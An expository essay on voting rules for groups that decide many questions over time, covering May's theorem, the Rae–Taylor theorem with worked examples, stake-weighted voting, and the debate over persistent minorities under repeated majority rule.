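# How Deciding Many Questions over Time Changes the Case for a Voting Rule

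## One group deciding many questions

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a group's ballots into a decision. Social choice theory studies these procedures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Many of its best-known results are about whether a rule treats the voters and the options properly in a single election. But most groups that vote do so repeatedly. The same councillors or club members decide one question this month and another the next, and a rule that looks faultless in each election can still leave some of them on the losing side for years.

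Researchers study this situation under several names, including perpetual voting, temporal voting and multi-issue voting. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) gives the examples of a university department that hires someone every year by a vote of its members and a coalition government whose parties must agree on a programme covering many issues. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) gives the example of colleagues who regularly have to agree on a meeting time.

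### Ballots, packages and satisfaction

In these cases, a fixed group of voters faces a series of questions, also called rounds. Each question has its own list of options, and the group picks exactly one. A package is a complete list of outcomes, one for each question.

On each question, voters mark every option they find acceptable, which is called an approval ballot. A voter's satisfaction with a package is the number of questions on which the voter approved the winning option. In symbols, if *A*(*i*, *j*) is the set of options that voter *i* approves on question *j*, and *d*(*j*) is the option that wins, then the satisfaction of *i* is the number of questions *j* for which *d*(*j*) belongs to *A*(*i*, *j*). Dividing by the number of questions gives satisfaction as a share.

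Suppose three friends choose between pizza, Thai food and curry on three evenings, and approve the following.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pizza, Thai | Thai | curry |
| Ben | pizza | pizza | pizza |
| Chloe | curry | Thai, curry | curry |

If the friends choose the option with the most approvals each evening, they get the package pizza, Thai, curry. Ana's satisfaction is 3, Chloe's is 2 and Ben's is 1. If they have pizza on Wednesday instead, Ana and Ben each have a satisfaction of 2 and Chloe has 1. The total falls from 6 to 5, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off friends narrows from two evenings to one.

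On a yes/no question each voter approves one of two options, so a voter's satisfaction is the number of times the group decided as they voted. Question-by-question majority decides each of these questions by simple majority, ignoring all the others. It is the natural starting point, partly because the obvious alternative, ranking whole packages of decisions, is unmanageable. The three friends have 27 packages to choose from, but 100 yes/no questions allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to rank. Groups in a hurry sometimes hold one vote on a whole package. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) uses the recurring example of friends ordering one pizza, who can vote on each topping in turn or hold a single vote between a pizza with every topping and one with none.

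Counting approvals makes sense only under two assumptions, which Jones and colleagues describe as standard in work on voting over many questions. The first is that preferences are separable. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018), a mathematical paper on referendums, defines a voter's preferences on a set of questions as separable if they do not depend on the outcome of the other questions. A car buyer's wish for advanced safety features, for example, probably does not depend on the number of cup holders. But a buyer who would pay for leather seats only if the car also had heated seats and a large screen does not have separable preferences, so a yes or no to leather seats means little on its own. The second assumption is that every question has the same value for every voter, so winning on a trivial question adds as much to the count as winning on an important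 one.

Real series of decisions often violate both assumptions. Chandak and colleagues concede that the questions in many of their examples are not completely separable, but they add that voters who learn each outcome before the next vote can adjust their ballots.

Ranked ballots, on which voters order the options from best to worst, show preferences among the options that approval ballots leave out. But Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) point out in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* that a ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable. She may find her second choice nearly as good as her first on one question and intolerable on the next, so counting the questions on which she is satisfied requires a cutoff that only the approval ballot provides.

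### Past ballots, future ballots

A rule for a series of questions can use more than the current ballots, and how much more depends on the situation. An offline rule uses all ballots on all questions before it settles any of them. The coalition parties negotiating a programme could use one, since everyone's views on every item are available at once. A semi-online rule settles the questions in order. At the tenth question, it can use the first ten sets of ballots and the total number of questions, but no later ballots. A committee with a fixed term and a fixed calendar of meetings could use such a rule. An online rule also uses only the ballots so far, but without knowing the total number of questions. It suits the department that hires every year with no end in view. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) studies the online setting, with sets of options arriving over many rounds and the group picking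 one option in each.

The difference matters because a guarantee about the whole series is harder to meet when future questions are unknown. For example, it is easier to give a group its preferred outcome on three of twelve questions if the total is known in advance.

All of these rules can take earlier questions into account. An online rule for the hiring department, for example, may favour members whose candidates have not won in earlier years. Question-by-question majority does not do this, and decides each question from the current ballots alone.

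### Criteria for a single vote

Theorists compare voting rules by listing properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. Several of these properties recur in the debate about repeated decisions, although theorists defined them for one decision at a time.

Equal treatment of voters, or anonymity, requires that the outcome stay the same if voters swap ballots. Equal treatment of options, or neutrality, requires that the labels of the options make no difference. On a yes/no question, this means that if everyone reverses their vote, the outcome reverses too.

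A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each rival in one-to-one comparison, and a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks it when there is one. Plurality rule, which counts only first choices, sometimes doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three options, in which 34% of the voters like *x* best and *z* least. The other 66% all put *x* last, but half of them like *y* best and half like *z* best. Under plurality rule *x* wins, but *y* is the Condorcet winner, since 66% of the voters prefer it to *x* and 67% prefer it to *z*. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If a third of the voters rank *x* above *y* above *z*, another third *y* above *z* above *x*, and the last third *z* above *x* above *y*, then each option loses to one of the others by two to one.

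A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome he or she prefers by casting a false ballot. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship of one voter if it accepts every possible set of rankings, always produces one winner and has at least three options that can win.

With two options, most of these difficulties vanish. Cycles cannot arise because one option always has at least as much support as the other, and a voter who votes falsely under majority rule only helps the option he or she likes less. Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) gives a stronger reason for majority rule in this case. May's theorem says that a rule for deciding between two options is majority rule if and only if it meets four conditions. The rule must accept every possible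 combination of votes, treat voters equally, treat the two options equally, and be positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if some voters switch towards an option, the outcome never moves away from that option, and if the vote was tied before, the switch breaks the tie in its favour.

A case with 100 voters and no abstentions shows how the proof works. Because the rule treats voters equally, only the number of votes on each side can matter, so every 50–50 split must give the same result. Reversing every vote in such a split produces another 50–50 split, so the result must stay the same, but equal treatment of the options requires it to flip. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one voter then switches from no to yes, making it 51–49, positive responsiveness breaks the tie towards yes, and further switches to yes cannot undo that. The same reasoning applies to no, so the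 rule must be majority rule.

Every rival rule therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Dictatorship and unequal voting weights treat voters unequally. Requiring two-thirds support for a change treats the options unequally because it favours the status quo, though a group may accept this for good reason, as when a jury starts from a presumption of innocence. A rule that chooses neither option unless one has two-thirds support is not positively responsive, since one voter switching sides can leave a tie unbroken.

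May's argument for majority rule is based on procedure, whereas the Rae–Taylor theorem is based on how well voters fare, measured by each voter's expected satisfaction. May's theorem covers only rules that decide a question from the votes on that question alone, so it does not rule out a rule that also uses the record of earlier decisions. Such a rule may decide today's question against today's majority and still treat all voters alike, and both options alike, over the series as a whole.

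### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 voters decide 100 yes/no questions. A bloc of 60 always votes together, and the other 40 always vote together on the opposite side. Under question-by-question majority, the 60 win every question, so each of them ends with a satisfaction of 100 and each of the 40 ends with 0.

The rule works properly in each of the 100 votes. The result does not depend on who cast which ballot, and reversing every vote would have reversed it. A member of the 40 who votes falsely only widens the defeat from 60–40 to 61–39. The winning option is the Condorcet winner on every question, and the resulting package is also a Condorcet winner among all packages, since 60 voters prefer it to any other. By May's conditions, the group could not have used a better rule on any of the questions.

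Yet the record looks unfair, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose every tally stays at 60 to 40 but the majority rotates. The voters sit in a circle, and voters 1 to 60 form the majority on the first question, voters 2 to 61 on the second, and so on round the circle. After 100 questions, every voter has won 60 times and lost 40 times. The tallies and the total satisfaction of 6,000 are the same in both versions, but the versions differ in whether the same people always lose. May's conditions apply to one question at a time, so they do not distinguish between the two series.

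In the original version, the 40 are a persistent minority, meaning a group whose members lose together on most or all questions. A group's size has little to do with whether it is a persistent minority. Chandak and colleagues describe a bloc of 51% that reports the same opinion in every round and so decides every round, leaving the other 49% at most to break ties.

With more than two options, a bloc may win every time without a majority. Hazon and colleagues imagine people who rank a language model's responses to a long series of prompts. Half of them always rank the most concise response first, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the response with the most first places is selected, the half who prefer concise responses get their first choice on every prompt and everyone else never does.

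Theorists and designers of voting systems have proposed four broad ways for a group to decide many questions over time. It can decide each question separately by majority rule. It can aim for proportional shares over the whole series, so that a bloc with 40% of the voters gets its way on about 40% of the questions. It can give each voter a budget of votes to spread over the questions, so that people can put more votes on the ones they care about most. Or it can decide by lottery, for instance by drawing one voter's ballot at random for each question and adopting its choice.

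## The case for majority rule on every question

May's theorem supports majority rule as a fair way to settle one question. Someone who will live under the same rule for years may also want to know how often the group will decide their way. In *Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) asked how many members of a political community must agree before it imposes a policy, and how each possible threshold would affect an individual member. He conjectured that simple majority rule serves members best if they cannot foresee which side they will be on. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

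Taylor considered a committee of *n* members that passes a motion when at least *k* of them support it, where *k* can be any number from 1 to *n*. A member loses when the committee rejects a motion the member supports or passes one the member opposes. Taylor assumed that members know nothing about their future preferences and vote independently of one another. Under these assumptions, simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance of losing, and therefore the highest expected satisfaction.

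### The proof

On a single yes/no question where *k* of the *n* voters want a yes, a yes agrees with *k* voters and a no agrees with *n* − *k*. Majority rule picks the option with the larger number, so no other rule can agree with more voters on that question.

Now suppose that nobody knows the voters' opinions in advance. Let *p*(*k*) be the probability that exactly *k* voters want a yes, and let *d*(*k*) be the number of voters who agree with the outcome when that happens. For a rule that treats voters equally, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, express the expected number of agreeing voters as the sum

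*p*(0)*d*(0) + *p*(1)*d*(1) + … + *p*(*n*)*d*(*n*).

The choice of rule affects the *d*(*k*) but not the probabilities. Majority rule makes every *d*(*k*) as large as possible, so it also maximizes the sum. The same reasoning covers rules that treat voters unequally, except that the sum then runs over every possible pattern of opinions, because it matters who wants what.

Nakada and colleagues compare majority rule with a two-thirds requirement in a group of nine. The two rules give the same result unless exactly five voters want the change. In that case, majority rule passes the change and five voters get the result they want, while the two-thirds rule blocks it and only four do. The expected number of voters who get the result they want is therefore higher under majority rule by the probability of that 5–4 split.

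The proof so far concerns the group's total. To extend it to each person, suppose the voters are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves the probability of every pattern of opinions unchanged. If the rule also treats them equally, each has the same chance of agreeing with the outcome, equal to the expected number of agreeing voters divided by *n*. Majority rule maximizes that number, so it also maximizes each voter's chance. A rule that privileges one voter could give that person a higher chance, but people who do not know which voter they will be can only go by the average, which majority rule maximizes over all rules.

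### Five voters

Suppose five voters form their opinions by independent tosses of a fair coin. The table gives the number of voters who agree with the outcome under majority rule and under a rule that requires unanimity for any change.

| Voters who want the change | Probability | Agree under majority rule | Agree under unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5/32 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10/32 | 3 | 3 |
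| 3 | 10/32 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5/32 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 110/32 agreeing voters under majority rule and 85/32 under unanimity. Dividing by five gives each voter's chance of agreeing with the outcome: 11/16 (about 69%) under majority rule and 17/32 (about 53%) under unanimity. If one fixed voter decides everything, that voter always agrees with the outcome and each of the other four agrees half the time, so the average chance of agreeing is (1 + 4 × ½)/5, or 60%.

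The figure of 11/16 also follows from considering one voter's position. The other four voters split two against two with probability 6/16, and then the fifth vote decides the question. With probability 10/16 the other four decide it among themselves, and the fifth voter agrees with the result half the time. The fifth voter therefore gets the outcome they want with probability 6/16 + 5/16 = 11/16. Under unanimity, the fifth vote makes a difference only when the other four all want the change, which happens with probability 1/16.

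The advantage of majority rule shrinks in large groups with evenly balanced opinions. If 101 voters are each independently as likely to want a change as not, the 100 voters other than any given voter split evenly only about 8% of the time, so majority rule gives each voter about a 54% chance of agreeing with the outcome. The advantage is larger when opinions lean one way. If each of five voters independently has an 80% chance of wanting the change, the average chance of agreement is about 81% under majority rule, 74% with a fixed decider and 53% under unanimity.

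### From equal chances to equal records

Suppose the five voters decide many questions and toss new coins for each. By the law of large numbers, the share of questions on which a voter agrees with the outcome approaches 11/16 as the number of questions grows. That share will usually lie between 59% and 78% after 100 questions, and between 66% and 72% after 1,000.

In this setting, question-by-question majority gives the highest total satisfaction and spreads it almost evenly. A fixed decider would leave one voter with 100% satisfaction and the others with about 50%. If the five voters took turns deciding, each would end up near 60%, which is equal but lower than under majority rule. A group like this has no reason to track past decisions, since chance evens out satisfaction over time.

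The result changes if each voter tosses the coin only once. Voters who get heads form one party, those who get tails form another, and the two parties vote on opposite sides of every later question. Each voter still has an 11/16 chance of being in the majority on any given question. But the larger party now wins every time, so each voter has a 5/16 chance of landing in the smaller party and never winning.

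Before the toss, expected satisfaction is the same in both versions, so people who care only about their expected number of wins should choose majority rule in either. But the theorem does not settle the choice for people who would give up some expected wins to avoid winning nothing. If the voters took turns deciding, a party with two members would win two questions in every five, and even a voter alone in a party would win one in five. Average satisfaction would fall from about 69% to 60%.

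### What correlated opinions change

Critics can object that real voters do not form their opinions by independent coin tosses. This objection affects each part of the argument differently, because each part depends on a different assumption.

The claim about the average does not require voters to be interchangeable or their opinions to be independent. Majority rule agrees with the most voters on every question, so it produces the most agreement in total over any series of questions, however closely the opinions are related. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, point out that the standard argument for majority rule extends to any pattern of correlation as long as all voters have equal stakes. In their example, a military threat may lead everyone to favour more defence spending at once. That kind of correlation raises average satisfaction because it makes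 majorities larger.

The claim that each person has the best possible chance requires that voters be interchangeable, or that the person not know which voter he or she will be. Here too, voters need not be independent of one another on the same question. But the claim about equal records does require something like independence from one question to the next. In the example of the two parties, the voters are interchangeable before the toss, yet their records end up as far apart as possible.

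How far real questions resemble fresh tosses depends on how much the majorities overlap. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a teaching text on voting theory, considers a pair of yes/no questions. If opinions on them reinforce each other completely, the smaller majority lies wholly inside the larger one. At the opposite extreme, the majorities overlap as little as possible and may share only one voter. If opinions are unrelated, the overlap falls in between, and it is barely more than a quarter of the voters when both majorities are as narrow as possible. Miller concludes that "the majority" is often many different groups, and suggests that this may make majority rule less problematic as an institution. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the majoritarian view of democracy cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities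 face.

A group that doesn't know how its members' opinions will be related can still ask for a minimum guarantee. Nakada and colleagues require that at least one voter agree with the outcome more than half the time, whatever the probabilities of the different patterns of opinion. Unanimity rule fails this test. Suppose that on each question four of five voters want a change, one opposes it, and chance picks the opponent. The opponent blocks the change every time, so each voter agrees with the outcome on only a fifth of the questions. Under a rule that always did the opposite, each would agree on four-fifths.

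Nakada and colleagues prove that the only rules that pass are weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. These rules give each voter a fixed, possibly unequal, number of votes and adopt the option with more votes. With an odd number of voters, simple majority rule is the only one that treats voters equally. With an even number, ties are possible, so no rule that treats voters equally passes. A casting vote for the chair, as in the United States Senate, removes the ties but treats the chair differently from everyone else.

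This is a good argument against unanimity and two-thirds requirements, but it does little for a persistent minority. With the fixed blocs of 60 and 40, majority rule easily passes the test because the same 60 voters win every time.

### When some voters have more at stake

The calculations so far count each win as equally valuable. But if 60 voters would each gain 1 from a proposal and 40 would each lose 3, majority rule passes it and the group loses 60 overall.

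Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stakes are how much the decision affects their interests, and strong feelings alone do not justify extra power. A person with three times as much at stake as another would cast three votes to the other's one. In the example, the 40 opponents would have 120 votes against 60, and the proposal would fail.

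The proof resembles the one for simple majority rule. Each person's votes equal that person's stake, so the side with more votes stands to gain more than the other side stands to lose, and its winning gives the higher total. Marc Fleurbaey generalized the Rae–Taylor theorem in this way, and Nakada and colleagues call the result the Rae–Taylor–Fleurbaey theorem. Under this theorem, a weighted majority rule maximizes the weighted sum of the voters' chances of agreeing with the outcome, whatever the probabilities of their opinions. Simple majority rule is the case with equal weights.

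Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own version also lets the group give priority to people who are badly off. It measures each person's interests under an option, *I*, and applies a function *f* that rises more and more slowly, so a given improvement counts for more when the person starts from a lower level. A person's voting weight between options *x* and *y* is the absolute difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes in their own interests, the weighted majority always prefers the option with the higher sum of *f*(*I*). Majority cycles cannot occur, because these sums rank all the options in a single order.

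They think equal votes are suitable where stakes are roughly equal, and that this is the case in general elections. They also think many institutions already roughly follow their principle. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and towns decide local matters themselves, which gives outsiders a weight of zero.

The weights would have to change from one question to the next, which would sometimes help a persistent minority. In the 60–40 case, the 40 would win whenever each of them had more than one and a half times as much at stake as each member of the majority. But if the stakes were equal on every question, the 40 would still lose them all. Weighting by stakes therefore answers the complaint that the majority overrides people who care more, but it doesn't ensure that the same people won't always lose.

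Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that knows everyone's stakes may still need a vote to find the best decision, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to someone and not which outcome is better for that person. For example, a town can know that a new road matters most to the people who live beside it without knowing whether they want it.

A second difficulty is that votes are not the same as power. If one voter has one vote and three others have two votes each, the first voter can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and treat proportionality as a guideline, adding that the gap between weights and power is small in large electorates. The philosophers Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting weights and, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy.

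A group could also apply the idea more crudely by deciding who gets a vote. According to *Optimal enfranchisement*, a study of decisions that affect some people more than others, a group should limit the vote to those with the highest stakes if the voters' opinions are interchangeable in advance. The more concentrated the stakes are, the fewer people should vote.

### What a rule can learn about stakes

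Groups often do not know how much each member has at stake, and members who are asked can exaggerate to gain influence. Schmitz and Tröger examine what a voting rule can achieve when each voter's stake is private. They first consider strategyproof rules that treat voters equally. Such rules cannot use the strength of preferences, because voters would overstate their stakes if doing so gave them more influence. These rules can only count how many people favour each option, and more support for an option must never make it less likely to win.

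Among these rules, majority rule gives every voter the highest expected utility if voters' utilities are independent of one another, or if they are positively correlated in a way that Schmitz and Tröger call affiliation. Affiliation roughly means that the more strongly one voter favours an option, the more likely the others are to favour it as well. Schmitz and Tröger also prove that, if utilities are independent, majority rule is best among the wider set of all rules that treat voters equally and under which each voter does best by reporting honestly when the others do. Some of those rules take the strength of preferences into account, but voters gain nothing from this on average.

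The result fails when strong preferences tend to belong to the minority. Schmitz and Tröger construct such a case with three voters. In a version with round numbers, a coin toss picks one of two options. Each voter then independently has a 10% chance of strongly preferring that option, with a stake of 3, and a 90% chance of mildly preferring the other, with a stake of 1.

When the three voters split two to one, the lone voter is the keen one in nine cases out of ten. If the majority gets its way, it gains 2 and the lone voter loses 3, so the group loses 1. In the tenth case, two keen voters outvote a mild one and the group gains 5. On average, following the majority in a split vote is worse than following the minority by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

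All three voters would therefore expect to do better under a rule that followed unanimous votes and tossed a coin after split ones. They would expect to do better still if the lone voter always won, but that rule would not be strategyproof, because a voter who knew that the other two disagreed could get the option he or she preferred by voting against it.

A bar's application to play music until three in the morning may matter slightly to most of the town and a great deal to the neighbours. When the stakes differ this much, a narrow majority is weak evidence that a decision is good for the group.

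Stakes may also differ between the two outcomes rather than between voters. If each opponent of a change would lose twice as much as each supporter would gain, the change raises total welfare only when more than two-thirds of the voters want it. Rae called such asymmetries positional preferences. Schmitz and Tröger note that any supermajority requirement can be the best one, depending on the size of the asymmetry.

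These results concern one question at a time. Schmitz and Tröger mention a theorem by Jackson and Sonnenschein that covers many independent decisions of the same kind. By linking the decisions, a group can get as close as it likes to the result it would reach if it knew everyone's utilities. So private stakes are a strong reason to use majority rule for a single vote, but a weaker one when the same people vote many times.

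### Questions with more than two options

With three or more options, there may be none that more than half the voters support, and a Condorcet-consistent rule is then the natural extension of majority rule. In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) looks for conditions under which the Condorcet winner is also the option with the highest total utility, accepting that there is no general connection between the two.

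A voter's utility difference between options *a* and *b* is their utility from *a* minus their utility from *b*. A majority prefers *a* if the median difference is positive, and *a* has the higher total utility if the mean difference is positive. If five voters have differences of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −5, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, so the majority prefers the option with the lower total utility.

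Pivato calls a set of preferences reasonable if, for every pair of options, the mean and median of voters' differences in utility have the same sign. A majority then prefers whichever of the two options has the higher total utility, so the option with the highest total beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner. With two options and equal stakes, every difference is either 1 or −1, so the mean and median have the same sign unless the vote is tied. The result is then the same as in the Rae–Taylor argument.

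The median of a set of numbers is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. So the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility whenever the gap between two options' averages is larger than the standard deviation of the voters' differences in utility. For closer cases, Pivato assumes that each voter's utilities come independently from the same probability distribution, and that for every pair of options, the mean and median difference in utility have the same sign. Normal distributions meet this condition, except where two options have exactly the same average. The probability that the preferences are reasonable then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. In an example with seven options and 10,000 voters, he puts it at 97.5% or more.

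He reaches similar results for spatial models, in which each voter has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it. If the ideal policies are spread symmetrically around a centre, the option closest to the centre is very likely both to be the Condorcet winner and to have the highest total.

This argument depends heavily on the condition on the distribution. Suppose that each voter independently has a 60% chance of gaining 1 from *a* rather than *b*, and a 40% chance of losing 3. The median difference is 1 and the mean is −0.6, so the distribution fails the condition. A small group might still choose *b*, which has the higher expected total. But as the electorate grows, it becomes more certain that *a* will be the Condorcet winner and that *b* would have been better for the voters as a whole.

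## Persistent minorities and the objection to repeated majority rule

The Rae–Taylor theorem gives people a good reason to accept majority rule if they cannot foresee which side they will be on. But some people can, such as the members of the bloc of 40 in the 60–40 example, who know before every vote that they will lose. Critics of majority rule argue that these people have a complaint, even though their votes count as much as anyone else's.

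### What makes a minority persistent

Political theorists define a persistent minority in slightly different ways. Da Silva (2024), in *A(nother) democratic case for federalism*, quotes Lee's definition of it as a group of people who are consistently in the minority over a series of votes. Abizadeh defines it as a group whose preferences conflict with those of a persistent majority on a broad range of issues over time. For the philosopher Thomas Christiano, it is a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way.

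Together, these definitions require a persistent minority to have the same members throughout, who mostly want the same outcomes and lose on most or all of a long series of questions. A minority on a single question need not meet these conditions. When the majority rotates round the circle of 100 voters, each vote has 40 losers, but nobody loses more than 40 times.

A voter who often loses by chance does not belong to a persistent minority. If 10,001 people toss a coin to form their opinion on each of 100 questions, on average more than 200 of them will lose at least 60 times. But they lose on different questions from one another, and they are no more likely than anyone else to lose on the next 100.

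A persistent minority also differs from a minority whose rights the majority violates. A majority can violate a group's rights in a single vote, even if the group usually wins. Dyck and Lascher studied California's ballot initiatives from 1946 to 2016 and found 15 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, ethnic, language, sexual or ideological minorities. But a group may lose every vote on bus routes, park hours and festival dates for twenty years without losing any right. Da Silva points out that this can happen even when the majority bears the group no ill will.

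### Why equal votes may not be enough

Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that persistent minorities weaken a democracy's authority. He sets out the reasoning in his *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011).

1. People disagree about justice and the common good, so their society must treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see. Christiano calls this public equality.
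2. An equal say in collective decisions meets this requirement because it serves interests that everyone has. It corrects for bias in other people's judgement, helps people to be at home in their society and affirms them as equals.
3. Members of a persistent minority have votes, but in effect they lack the means to affect law and policy.
4. The interests that justify giving everyone a say therefore suffer in their case too.
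5. If denying people a say violates public equality, the existence of a persistent minority violates it as well.

In Christiano's theory, democratic decisions have authority because they realize public equality, so the existence of a persistent minority weakens that authority. He does not conclude that the society should give up democracy, because handing power to an even smaller group is unlikely to protect the minority better. He requires only that every significant group have some minimum of influence. The 40 lack that minimum if they win none of 100 questions, but the requirement does not settle whether 10 wins would be enough or whether they are owed 40.

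The legal scholar Lani Guinier offers a shorter argument in *The Tyranny of the Majority*. As *Dissent, Diversity, and Democracy* (2013) summarizes it, majority rule is fair on the assumption that majorities shift and people take turns winning. Someone who loses today can then accept the result because they will win other votes. This assumption fails for the fixed bloc of 40, which never gets a turn.

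Abizadeh argues that democracy requires political equality, and that people gain power from being among others who are disposed to act as they do, even if they have no influence over those others. He calls this the power of numbers. A member of the 60 can expect a majority to support any proposal they support, while a member of the 40 can expect a majority to oppose it. On this view, their power is unequal even though their votes have equal weight. Abizadeh concludes that equality sometimes requires institutions, such as federalism, that depart from formally equal procedures.

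He applies the argument only to groups whose members share a position in a social structure, such as one based on language, ethnicity, race, class or geography. Otherwise libertarians and Bolsheviks could demand extra power just because few people agree with them.

### Equal procedure and unequal luck

A defender of majority rule can answer that political equality concerns what each person may contribute to a decision. Each of the 40 may speak, make proposals, try to persuade the others and cast a vote that counts as much as any other. Whether they win depends on what other people think, and nobody has a right to agreement. Compensating people for losing would give some opinions more weight than others.

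Mráz, in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?*, rejects the Equal Power View, on which giving permanent minorities more than equal power is always objectionable to some degree. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, raises a related objection to Christiano's view, that if serious injustice to vulnerable groups can weaken democratic authority, the value of democracy may seem to depend entirely on its results. Christiano replies that only injustices that publicly treat people as unequal weaken this authority, so it can survive a wide range of outcomes, including some very unjust ones.

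The claim about power faces a more technical objection. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters. In every referendum, all the white voters support white supremacy and all the Black voters oppose it. Ingham and Kolodny accept that each Black voter has an objection but deny that it can be a lack of individual voting power, because no single voter of either race can change the result.

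Abizadeh measures power by giving voters partial credit for being on the winning side. The score is the number of votes needed to win divided by the number cast for the winner. In a group of five, each member of a winning side of three scores 1, each member of a winning side of four scores 3/4, and each voter scores 3/5 if the vote is unanimous. Extended to the 60–40 example, where 51 votes are needed, this formula gives 51/60, or 0.85, to a member of the 60 who votes with the bloc and 51/61, or about 0.84, to a member of the 40 who crosses over. By this measure, the two voters have almost the same power.

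Ingham and Kolodny disagree with Abizadeh about what else to imagine changing when one voter votes differently. Abizadeh's argument works if the other members of the majority would change their votes too, because the same social causes shape all their preferences. Ingham and Kolodny object that this mistakes correlation for power. They compare the voter to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when it is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he cannot make it rain. They argue that to measure a voter's power, one should imagine changing only that person's vote.

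Measured this way, a member of a minority can have more power than a member of the majority. In another of their examples, voters 4 and 5 oppose voter 1 on every question, while voters 2 and 3 join her on one question in five and otherwise side with voters 4 and 5. Voter 1 therefore loses four times out of five, but when voters 2 and 3 join her, the vote is three to two and her vote decides it. Voter 5 wins much more often but never casts a deciding vote. Supporting the option that voter 1 prefers has an expected score of 0.20 for her and 0.15 for voter 5, and supporting the other option has an expected score of 0.68 for her and 0.60 for him.

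This is a strong objection to the claim about individual power, and it also weakens Christiano's third premise. The 40 do lack the means to affect the law, but so does each member of the 60 taken alone. The two sides differ only as groups, since the outcome would change if the 60 changed their minds together but not if the 40 did. Ingham and Kolodny mention this inequality between groups as one possible basis for the complaint. They also suggest that the complaint may be about preferences that go unsatisfied in vote after vote, or about the policies that result, and neither of these depends on a theory of voting power.

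Defenders of equal procedure still have to say that the fixed and rotating versions of the 60–40 example are equally fair, since both use the same procedure. Some people will accept that. But the argument that nobody deserves extra weight for an unpopular opinion does not show that the group must keep this procedure, because a rule that takes past results into account can also treat all voters alike.

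### When majorities break up

Another reply is that majorities rarely stay together long enough to create a persistent minority. Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that unstable majorities can make a political system more stable, because losers have a reason to keep taking part if they can hope to split the winning coalition. Anthony McGann used similar reasoning in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) to argue that simple majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority requirements do.

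Suppose blocs of 40, 35 and 25 voters divide a budget of 90, and each bloc wants as much as possible for itself. The table starts with a division that gives the smallest bloc nothing, then lists three proposals that each defeat the one before.

| Budget | Bloc of 40 | Bloc of 35 | Bloc of 25 | Votes for it against the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 45 | 0 | |
| First change | 50 | 0 | 40 | 65 |
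| Second change | 0 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Third change | 40 | 50 | 0 | 75 |

Under simple majority rule, the smallest bloc can always tempt one of its rivals with a better offer, so no bloc's defeat is final. If every change needed two-thirds of the votes, the first change would fail with 65 votes, and the bloc of 25 could never get anything without the consent of both rivals. The two-thirds requirement protects whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, and that may not be the group that most needs protection.

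None of this helps the 40 while the other 60 stay together. The 60 can win without the 40 and so have no reason to offer them anything. Christiano describes such cases, in which a society is split into insular groups with little in common and one group can always win without compromising.

But a bloc of 60 can lose after a small split. If 11 of its members, fewer than one in five, side with the 40, the 40 win by 51 to 49. A minority of 20 would need 30 of the other 80 just to tie. The reply is therefore most convincing for large minorities whose opponents often disagree among themselves, and weakest for small ones.

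### Rights and self-government

A society could also keep majority rule and limit what majorities may decide. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes protections for rights from protections for interests. The US Bill of Rights protects individual rights, and some power-sharing systems protect the rights of ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Federalism, which gives regions final authority over certain subjects, protects the interests of local majorities against national majorities.

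Rights protect a persistent minority from some of the worst outcomes by removing certain questions from the majority's control, but the minority still loses on the rest. If 10 of the 100 questions concern basic liberties and courts settle all 10 in favour of the 40, the 40 still lose the other 90. Christiano thinks that public equality covers only democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, so majorities still decide most legislation.

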